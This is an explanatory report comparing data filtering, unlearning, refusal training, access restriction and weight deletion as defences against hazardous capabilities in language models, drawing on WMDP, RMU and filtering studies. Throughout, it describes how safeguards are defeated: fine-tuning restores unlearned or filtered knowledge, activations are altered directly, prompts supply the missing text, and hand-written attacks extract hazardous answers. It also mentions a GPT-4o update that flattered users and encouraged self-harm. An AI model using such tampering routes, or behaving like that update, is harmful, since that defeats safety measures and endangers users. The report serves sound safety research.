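# Ranking measures against hazardous AI capabilities: data filtering, unlearning, fine-tuning, access restriction and weight deletion

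## What are the measures, and what do completeness and reversibility mean?

A hazardous capability is something an AI model can do that could help cause severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

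Someone who finds or fears a hazardous capability in a model can act in five ways. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove particular knowledge or abilities. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Access restriction limits who may use the model, for what, and through which filters. Weight deletion destroys the model. Workplace safety has a standard order for such choices, the hierarchy of hazard controls. There is no agreed order for AI models, and developers follow their own policies.

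### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes text, in numerical form, through many layers of small calculating units. The strengths of the connections between units are called the model's weights. Software sets the weights during training by giving the network a stretch of text, comparing its prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights contain whatever the model has learned about grammar, law or chemistry. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model.

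Developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. Pretraining then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning, the second round of training, uses much smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as demonstrations of good answers, or rewards for answers that people rate highly. The developer then builds the model into a larger system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing to models such as GPT-5. Deployment opens the system to users, usually through an app or an API (a channel through which other programs send requests and receive answers). The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

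Much of the difficulty with the measures below arises because deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a record from a database, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. An engineer who wants to erase what a model has learned about a certain virus has no entry to look up, and no precise way to find the weights responsible or to change them without affecting anything else.

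### What each measure changes

| Measure | Stage | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before training | The data |
| Unlearning | After pretraining | The weights, so that the capability is gone |
| Refusal training | Fine-tuning | The behaviour, by way of the weights |
| Access restriction | Deployment | The set of users and permitted uses |
| Weight deletion | Any time | Whether the model exists |

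Developers filter data with keyword lists and classifiers, programs that sort documents into dangerous and harmless. Most leading laboratories do at least a basic version of this, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Unlike the other measures, filtering requires developers to decide what to leave out before there is a model to test, so they must rely on a forecast of what the model could do without filtering.

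Unlearning and refusal training are easy to confuse because both usually consist of further training on an existing model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that unlearning removes a capability in every context, whereas safety training leaves it in place and trains the model to use it selectively. If a model has unlearned virology, a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker get the same useless answer. With refusal training, the answer depends on how legitimate the request looks, and the only evidence of that is what the user has typed.

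Access restriction controls the use of a model without changing its weights. Its forms include identity checks, tiers of access and staged release, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. For example, a developer might let verified medical researchers use a version that discusses pathogens more freely. The Forum classes filters on requests and answers separately, but this report includes them here because they also leave the weights unchanged. The most extreme form of access restriction is de-deployment, in which the developer takes the model out of service for everyone but keeps the weights.

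Weight deletion means destroying every copy of the weights that the holder controls, including backups. It is the least selective of the five measures because it removes the model's harmless abilities along with the dangerous one. Bogen and colleagues mention erasing a whole model in the context of European data-protection law, and regard it as an extreme response to one person's request to have their data deleted.

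### Removal and suppression

Data filtering and unlearning aim at removal, which means that the capability should not be in the weights at all. Suppression is the lesser result in which a model stops showing a capability that its weights still contain. Refusal training and output filters are designed to suppress. Unlearning may also achieve only suppression, and a user who types a dangerous question may see no difference between the two. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, finds that some methods aim to eliminate the knowledge, while others restrict the output and may leave the knowledge in place.

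What would count as removal? The older research on unlearning has an exact answer. Let D be the training data and F the part of it that the model should forget. Now imagine a fresh model, trained on D without F. An unlearning method succeeds if its product is indistinguishable from that fresh model or, in the relaxed version that most researchers adopt, if the distance between the two stays within a chosen tolerance τ:

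Dist(unlearned model, model trained on D without F) ≤ τ

Because training involves chance, the comparison is strictly between probability distributions over models, and the distance can be measured in either the weights or the behaviour. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on terminology, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this guarantee, which most safety work does not offer. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making starts from a policy about what the model should not do, and has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Yoon and colleagues class attempts to lower a model's scores on questions about hazardous subjects as capability suppression. People commonly use "unlearning" more loosely, for any change to a trained model's weights meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities.

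The strict definition suits someone who wants their records out of a model, but it is the wrong test for a hazardous capability. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer can delete a telephone number from the data and retrain, yet the new model may still produce it because it has learned from other numbers what numbers look like. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model might combine harmless general knowledge of chemistry with unrelated techniques to help with a dangerous synthesis. An unlearned model could therefore match the retrained model perfectly and still be dangerous, because the retrained model is dangerous too. Judging a model by its answers alone is also inadequate, since a model that refuses everything would pass.

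A tester can learn more by attacking the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes stress tests in which a red team, a group of people acting as attackers, tries to break a model's safeguards to measure how hard the dangerous capability is to reach. The team may get advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. For unlearning, the natural attack is to try to restore the capability and record how much effort it takes. If a little fine-tuning restores it, the capability was probably still in the weights after unlearning.

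### Two meanings of "retraining"

In the comparison with a fresh model, "retraining" means training a new model from scratch. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call this the "gold standard" of unlearning, but that it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models because the developer discards all the earlier training. Elsewhere, "retraining" means fine-tuning an existing model, as when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes bad actors who disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples.

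That assessment puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reportedly cost about $10,000. The phrase "they retrained the model" can therefore describe either the most expensive remedy available or a cheap attack. The terms "training from scratch" and "fine-tuning" distinguish the two.

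### Completeness, durability and reversibility

Completeness is the share of the risk that a measure removes while it is in force. Durability is how much effort, data or time another party needs to undo it. Reversibility is whether those who took the measure can undo it, and what that would require.

How completely a measure removes a risk is separate from how easily it can be reversed. Suppose a developer switches off a model's public service but keeps the weights. The measure is complete for users of that service, since none of them can get dangerous help from it anymore. It is also easy to reverse, because the developer can switch the service back on. Now suppose the developer deletes the weights instead. Nobody can reverse that, and the most the developer could do is train another model from scratch. But if a thief has already copied the weights, deletion doesn't affect the thief's copy,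 and it removes no more risk from the service's users than switching the service off did.

How complete a measure is depends on which risks one counts. If, to use invented figures, 90 per cent of the danger from this model came from its users and 10 per cent from theft of the weights, switching off the service would remove 90 per cent of the danger. Deleting the weights before any theft would remove all of it. Deleting them after a theft would remove no more than switching off the service, and the developer would have lost the model for good.

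A measure's durability depends on what access the other party has to the model. A person who can only send requests must find wording that gets past the safeguards. A person with the weights can tamper, that is, modify the weights or the model's internal activity to bring back what a safeguard blocked. Filters that sit outside the model can be a serious obstacle to a customer who can only send requests, but they don't stop someone who has the weights, such as a thief, because that person can run the model without them.

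The literature sometimes conflates durability and reversibility. The Frontier Model Forum warns that unlearning methods "may be reversible with relatively modest effort", meaning that someone could restore the capability by fine-tuning on a small dataset. In the terms defined above, that is low durability, whereas reversibility is the developer's own ability to undo the measure. A developer can easily undo unlearning if it kept a copy of the old weights, but that copy still has the hazardous capability and remains a target for theft.

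### Publishing the weights

Decisions that create a risk can also be irreversible, and publishing a model's weights is the main example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it is an open-weight model, and people were downloading it more than three million times a month.

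Hosting sites can take a published model down, which hinders casual users, but a motivated person may already have a copy or can find one posted elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the developer also no longer has a central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or pass on the weights. Developers can embed identifying marks that help to trace modified versions, but these marks do not let them recover the copies.

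Most of the five measures become less effective once the weights are published. Access restriction and deletion depend on the developer's control of the weights, and after publication the developer controls only one copy among many. The effects of earlier filtering, unlearning or refusal training remain in the published weights, but anyone with a copy can tamper with them. Later repairs may not reach every copy, because the developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a developer who withholds the weights can still publish them later.

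### One model, five measures

Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Alder, and its testers find that Alder gives dangerous help in biology. The company has not published the weights and, as far as it knows, holds the only copies.

Data filtering can't change Alder, which is already trained. The company can remove the dangerous material from its data and train a successor from scratch, but Alder will remain as capable as before until the company applies another measure to it.

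If the company chooses unlearning, it trains Alder further until Alder's answers on the dangerous subjects are useless to everyone, including vaccine researchers. The company must then try to restore the capability to find out whether it is gone or merely hidden.

Refusal training teaches Alder to turn down requests that look dangerous but leaves its knowledge of biology in the weights. A student with an ordinary question about infection should still get an answer.

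Under access restriction, the company leaves Alder itself unchanged. It either puts filters in front of the model and allows only laboratories whose identity it has checked to use the full biological abilities, or withdraws Alder from service. The company can lift these limits at any time, which helps if the alarm was false but is a weakness if it later gives in to impatient customers.

Weight deletion ends Alder's usefulness along with its danger, provided that the company finds every backup and that no copy has already got out.

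The company could combine these measures by restricting access to Alder now, training the successor on filtered data, and deleting Alder when the successor is ready.

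## Does filtering the training data keep a dangerous capability out?

Removing nearly all text about a subject from the training data should leave a model with little knowledge of it, so a user who gets past the model's refusals would still get nothing useful. In published experiments on small models, this has worked fairly well. The best filters brought scores on some tests of a sensitive subject close to the level of guessing, with little change in general ability, and the effect survived far more tampering than earlier safeguards had. However, someone who supplies the missing text in a prompt can restore much of the capability, and someone who has the weights and enough data can teach the model the subject.

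### From web pages to a filtered model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter, trained models on the data it let through, and published the method and the models. They worked at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted to keep a model from learning biology that someone planning a biological attack would need along the way. This knowledge is a stand-in for the dangerous kind and does little harm in itself, so they could report their results openly.

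The researchers started with about 410 million web documents for the main part of pretraining and another 89 million for a shorter final phase with more science in it. Running a large language model over all of them would have cost too much, so the first screen was a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model picked out candidate terms from some 15,000 scientific papers on subjects related to biological threats. The researchers kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers. A program then searched every document for the terms. More than 90 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.

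In a test on a mixture of scientific papers and web pages, this screen caught 98 per cent of the documents on the dangerous subject, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were on that subject. To avoid discarding all the harmless ones, the second stage uses a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, to estimate how likely each flagged document is to concern the subject. If any part of a document scores above a threshold, the classifier rejects the whole document. The researchers set the threshold at about 1 per cent because they preferred losing harmless text to letting dangerous text through.

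After removing documents, the researchers filled some of the gaps with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the training data still contained a normal amount of science. They then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also trained a model of the same design on the same amount of unfiltered text, so any difference between it and the filtered models should come from the filter.

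The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter discards every document that the word list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase and 9.36 per cent in the final phase. The weak filter does the same in the main phase but adds the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 per cent. Even with the classifier used in both phases, filtering added only 0.83 per cent to the computation for training.

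### What the filtered models knew

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. But always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other language models could answer almost a third of the questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers dropped those questions. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side and is scored on which answer it rates as the most probable continuation of the question.

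| Test | Unfiltered twin | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Weapons-related biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

On the harder version, the filtered models score at or near the level of guessing. The multiple-choice result is less impressive. The unfiltered but otherwise identical model beat guessing by 18 percentage points, and the weakly filtered model still beat it by 9. The scores don't show how much of that 9-point margin comes from knowledge of biology rather than skill at multiple-choice tests, since a model that sees all the options can rule out the implausible ones.

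Filtering barely reduced general ability. The strong filter lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, by under two points, and the weak filter hardly changed it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account for general readers, describes the researchers' surprise that removing about a tenth of the data had so little effect. They concluded that filtering too little is probably a more common mistake than filtering too much.

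These figures measure completeness only narrowly, because WMDP-Bio tests facts, and a person who wants a model's help with a weapon also needs planning and help with practical difficulties. The unfiltered twin also posed little danger. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50 per cent on the original test, and it was weaker than other open-weight models of its size. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a body of knowledge out of a small model, but not how much of the risk from a leading model it would remove. Nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

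### Teaching the subject back

The results on durability are stronger. To simulate an attacker who has the weights, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the same collection of papers behind the test questions. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered twin.

The researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. After a small amount of fine-tuning, the model performed as it had before circuit breaking. Other safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues estimate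 that filtering resists fine-tuning more than ten times as well as such safeguards.

Even harmless fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking. When the researchers fine-tuned the protected model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, the protection quickly wore off, while the filtered models knew no more about weapons than before. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could remove the safeguard unintentionally. The result also shows that circuit breaking suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, since unrelated articles can't have taught the model virology.

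The attack took little computing power, however. Its 10,000 steps ran for about 17 hours on two specialised chips, compared with roughly 15,600 chip-hours to train the model. The main obstacle for an attacker is assembling a large and well-chosen collection of papers. A group with a good scientific library may restore much of the capability, but one with only a few documents will restore almost none. EleutherAI claims only that the filter resists tampering, and expects that enough good data will eventually overcome it. It hopes this resistance will be sufficient against "data-scarce actors".

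The most effective kind of tampering was altering the filtered models' internal activity directly, without changing their weights. This noticeably raised their multiple-choice scores, but not their scores on the harder version. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts that contain worked examples. The researchers also trained filtered models on false statements about biological threats, to make them misinformed as well as ignorant. That failed, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

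### Text in the prompt, and O'Brien's second thoughts

A filtered model can still use information that was kept out of its training data if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guess without the abstract, but came close to an otherwise identical unfiltered model when they had it. Circuit breaking held up better when the abstract was supplied, because it interferes whenever the subject comes up, whether the information came from training or the prompt. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

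Even when harmful text is easy to find, a model may still help a person use it, because access to the text is only part of what they need. A model that can read the text, plan the work and correct mistakes may supply the rest. In 2025 the paper argued in a footnote that the model adds little in such cases, because a person can find the text without it. O'Brien has since abandoned that argument. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of the previous summer. He can write code himself but still gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock, and people working in a laboratory could benefit in the same way.

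O'Brien now fears that companies treat filtering as a robust solution and that his own paper made it look more effective than it is. He considers it insufficient for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model or give it the missing text. He wants developers to invest in methods that stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject as well as from learning it, and he doubts that scaling up known techniques will be enough to produce them. He is judging where the field is going rather than reporting a new experiment, but the 2025 results already support his central point, since every defence tested failed against the combined attack. Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, similarly argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make tampering burdensome.

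The warning applies less to closed models, because their developers control the prompt as well as the weights and can screen what a search tool returns. EleutherAI even sees an advantage here, since a developer could train on filtered data and then let trusted scientists connect the model to a library of the missing material, while everyone else uses the model without it.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

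Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, filtering text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the data for one model in each pair. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which removed about a third of the margin over the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Scores on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology exams, did not drop significantly at the chosen setting. The researchers left for later work the question of whether the effect survives tampering.

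The difference between Anthropic's figure of a third and the larger effect in *Deep Ignorance* is hard to interpret because the two studies used different data, filters and models, and Anthropic's covered more subjects. Anthropic also chose a threshold that left harmless abilities intact, whereas *Deep Ignorance* deliberately filtered too much.

A classifier's test score may not predict how well it filters training data. Chen and colleagues first tested theirs on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions, did best but was too expensive to run over the whole training set, so the researchers used a much smaller fine-tuned model that did nearly as well. They then tried adding the large model as a second check. A model trained on data filtered in these two steps did slightly better on the dangerous questions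 than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents in their test. If so, a developer has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

Anthropic has not made filtering its main defence against chemical and biological misuse, preferring classifiers that screen requests and answers. A member of its safeguards staff explained that removing only the text that deals directly with weapons had small effects, and broader removal had mixed ones. Removing enough to make a model truly unhelpful to an attacker would probably take out so much chemistry and biology that scientists would lose a valuable tool. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers objected that this account left out details needed to judge it, such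 as how elaborate the filter was and whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology. That replacement had made up for most of the loss in the EleutherAI experiments. Both sides could be right, since it is much easier to reduce the facts a model knows on a test than to make it useless to an attacker.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards useful text when only one paragraph is dangerous, and it can miss a dangerous sentence on an otherwise harmless page. Models do learn from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from a few French phrases on English pages.

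In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered single tokens. They could not afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they used medicine as a substitute for a dangerous capability and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. One version of the method keeps those tokens as context but does not train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a blank placeholder.

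With the placeholder method, the largest model tested (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation about thirtyfold. On questions from medical licensing and entrance exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse in biology and showed no loss in more distant subjects.

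Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, across a range from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. This is encouraging, but even 1.8 billion weights is small, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a handful of search results.

Rathi and Radford also tested how much text an attacker would need to restore the medical ability. The placeholder method required 13 times as much as RMU, a well-known unlearning technique, while whole-document filtering required only 1.5 times as much as RMU. The second figure is far below the factor of ten in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments measured recovery differently. Rathi and Radford counted the text needed to catch up completely with an unfiltered model, while O'Brien's group measured how far a model had recovered after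 a fixed amount of training. Still, the lower figure is a reason not to treat "ten times more durable" as a general property of document filters. With all these methods, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to the computation used to train them, though unlearning weakened faster with size than filtering did.

In these experiments, ignorance of a subject mostly did not stop models from learning when to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, models whose training data had medical tokens replaced refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing more harmless ones. The researchers think the task is easy because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Models trained on document-filtered data did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

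Every filter depends on correct labels, and gradient routing is meant to reduce that dependence. During training, software computes a gradient for each piece of text, which is a set of small adjustments to the model's weights. Gradient routing sends the adjustments from dangerous text to a reserved part of the network, which the developer can delete after training. Cloud and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and a version from December 2025 is called selective gradient masking. Rathi and Radford explain that what the model has learned about the subject could help sort text that nobody labelled correctly. If the method works at scale, it would also make the removal easier to reverse. A developer who kept a copy of the reserved part could restore it for vetted users, but that copy would be a target for theft.

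### What filtering costs

Filtering, like unlearning, withholds the knowledge from every user, including people with good reasons to ask, and a better classifier would not change that. Average scores on general exams don't show this loss. Removing so much text may also have side effects in areas that no standard test covers, a possibility O'Brien and colleagues mention.

Labelling errors are a separate problem, which better engineering can reduce. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, since a large model can learn harmless subjects from what remains, but the model will be somewhat weaker in every subject. Labelling is harder in real training sets because they contain many languages and, increasingly, images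 and video.

Some dangerous capabilities don't come from any particular set of documents. Much of the skill of breaking into a computer system lies in understanding software and finding its faults, which programmers also need to do. A developer could remove hacking manuals and still end up with a model that works out attacks from its general knowledge of code. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, or dangerous abilities that a model pieces together from harmless text.

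As a rough rule, filtering works best on a large, distinct body of factual knowledge. It has done worse against general habits such as rude or hateful language, and models that had seen less of such text were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a habit requires no precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents that a filter can find. Casper and colleagues also list very narrow scientific topics and a filter that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss among the poor results. The rule is a guess from a handful of published studies, most of them on biology.

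The biggest drawback of filtering may be that it has to be done before training. A filter that is ready by then adds less than 1 per cent to the computation, but if the developer discovers the hazard afterwards, the same filter requires a second pretraining run. For the 6.9-billion-weight models, that run took about five days on 128 chips, which a well-funded research group can afford, but a run for a leading commercial model is far beyond such a group's means. Casper and colleagues also point out that a filter's faults may show only at the end of a long run, when the developer has already spent the money.

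The opposite mistake, filtering too much, is much easier to correct. The developer can train the missing material back in, and Rathi and Radford found that this would be reasonably efficient because most of the filter's effect comes early in training. They suggest that a company could offer the public the filtered model and give trusted users a version with the knowledge restored. Filtering is fairly reversible for the developer, who has already sorted the removed data, but an attacker would have to collect that data first and would find the same job expensive. This difference favours filtering when a developer is unsure whether a subject is dangerous, at least if the scientists who need the subject can wait for the second version.

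### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell how well filtering works in commercial models. In 2025 EleutherAI noted that several developers reported filtering their data for safety, but none described the method, the amount removed or the effect on the model's abilities. In 2026 Casper and colleagues complained that model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models, still often omit how much data a filter removed and how much computation it used. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a disappointing result reflects a limit of filtering or a badly made filter.

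The safety filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate text, sexual content and personal information, but does not report how much text was removed. It mentions no filter for knowledge of weapons, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs.

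## Does unlearning remove a capability or only hide it?

Filtering can't help with a model that has already been trained. A developer who discovers the hazard at that point can try unlearning, which costs a small fraction of what a second pretraining run would. But in most published tests, the knowledge was still in the weights afterwards, and modest fine-tuning brought it back. One approach has come close to removing the knowledge in small experiments, but it requires training a new or partly scrambled copy of the model, which eliminates most of the cost saving.

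### From personal records to capabilities

Unlearning began as a response to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, and deleting a record from the company's database is not enough if a model has memorised it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) credit Cao and Yang with introducing the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. The exact standard described earlier, a match with a model that never trained on the data, comes from this privacy work, but researchers working on large language models settle for approximations. These fit the law badly because it treats deletion as all or nothing, whereas existing checks give only a probability that the information is gone, as Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*.

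A developer trying to remove a dangerous capability has no list of what to delete, unlike a company that receives a privacy request. A model may have learned its virology from textbooks, news reports and lecture notes, and some of it from pages about something else. The developer therefore works with two collections of examples, a forget set that represents what the model should lose and a retain set that represents what it should keep. Lee and colleagues note that neither has to be part of the original training data. The method must generalise from the forget set to all similar material, and the developer has to choose examples that show where the dangerous subject ends and ordinary science begins.

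### The standard test

Most work on unlearning hazardous knowledge uses a test and a method from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions in the filtering experiments come from this test.

The researchers first worked out how a model might help an attacker at each stage, such as when planning a biological attack or keeping control of a hacked computer. They then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it. Experts removed questions that would have been hazardous to publish. WMDP therefore measures dangerous knowledge indirectly, on the assumption that a model without this related knowledge also lacks the dangerous knowledge itself.

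Li and colleagues checked this assumption with 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. A model with 7 billion weights scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. That supports using WMDP as a substitute, though only for factual questions. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a model that scores well isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a workable sequence of steps.

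### How RMU works

The method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It acts on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as the model reads a text. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy, comparing the two at one fairly early layer (the seventh, in the smallest model tested). The training minimises a quantity with two parts:

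L_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over harmless tokens of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here h_new(t) is the activations at token t in the model being trained, and h_old(t) is the activations at the same token in the frozen copy. The vector u is a fixed, randomly chosen direction, and c sets how far along it the activations should go. The first part is small when hazardous text produces activations close to c·u, which have nothing to do with what the text means. The second is small when harmless text produces the same activations as before. The weight α sets how much preserving other abilities counts. Training adjusts only three layers, and the researchers tried runs of 150 to 500 steps.

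The direction in which the activations are pushed hardly matters. In an earlier version, Li and colleagues pushed them towards those of a "novice", but later found that the benefit came from making the activations very large. The model's later layers cannot process such large values, so it produces gibberish when the subject comes up.

The forget set for biology consisted of scientific papers, including the ones the test questions were based on. The forget set for cybersecurity consisted of passages on hacking from a code-hosting site. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of useful knowledge.

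The scores before and after unlearning, in per cent, were as follows. Guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These results were much better than those of three earlier methods, the best of which lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 43.8 per cent and cut its general score by seven points. But because the biology papers included the sources of the questions, the table doesn't show how well RMU works on dangerous material that a developer failed to collect.

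Scores in neighbouring subjects also fell heavily, even though the general score dropped only slightly. Zephyr's score on ordinary virology fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent, which is no better than guessing, and Yi's score on computer security fell from 84 to 46. Scores on college biology fell much less. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much, and suggest that a retain set closer to the dangerous subject might help. They had avoided one because RMU worked better when the retain and forget sets were very different.

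### Signs that the knowledge was still there

Li and colleagues tried several ways to recover the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the model's activations. Because the probes did only slightly better than chance, the researchers concluded that RMU does more than superficially mask the knowledge. They also ran an automated search for text that would make Yi answer two dangerous questions. The search succeeded within 50 rounds on the original model, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

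The same paper also contains evidence against removal. The researchers remark that RMU changes only three layers and so may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the hacking texts, its cybersecurity score recovered. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reports that people later got hazardous information out of an RMU model through conversation alone, using attacks they wrote by hand. The failure of a few probes and one automated attack had therefore been weak evidence that RMU removed the knowledge.

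The fine-tuning result is also ambiguous. If a model answers questions about hacking after being trained on hacking texts, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the subject again. The number of training steps it needed can distinguish the two only if we know how many a model that had never learned the subject would need. Many researchers, including Che and colleagues in their 2025 work on evaluating models through tampering, still use resistance to fine-tuning as their main criterion.

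### A test that separates recovery from relearning

Deeb and Roger found a way around the ambiguity. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose that a model knows the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the resulting weights should be no different, apart from chance, from what they would have been if the true year were 1949. Let θ be the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights after it, and Y the right answer. Removal then means that the mutual information between weights and answer, the amount that one reveals about the other, is zero:

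I(U(θ); Y) = 0

To estimate this, they take a set of independent facts, such as the years of notable events in the twentieth century. They make the model unlearn all of them, fine-tune it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the date of one event doesn't help the model work out the date of another, so if it answers the held-back questions correctly, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

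They tested Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, using 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for the questions. Besides dates, they used general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They compared RMU with two other methods. One reverses ordinary training on the forget set to make correct text less probable, and the other trains the model on wrong answers.

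After fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy of the original model given the same fine-tuning. This held for every method and all three sets of facts, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, fine-tuning still recovered most of the dates.

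The 88 per cent figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone would score 25 per cent. For example, if the original model scored 65 per cent and the recovered model 57, the ratio would be 88 per cent, but the recovered model would have kept about 80 per cent of the original's margin over guessing. Most of the knowledge would still have been hidden rather than removed.

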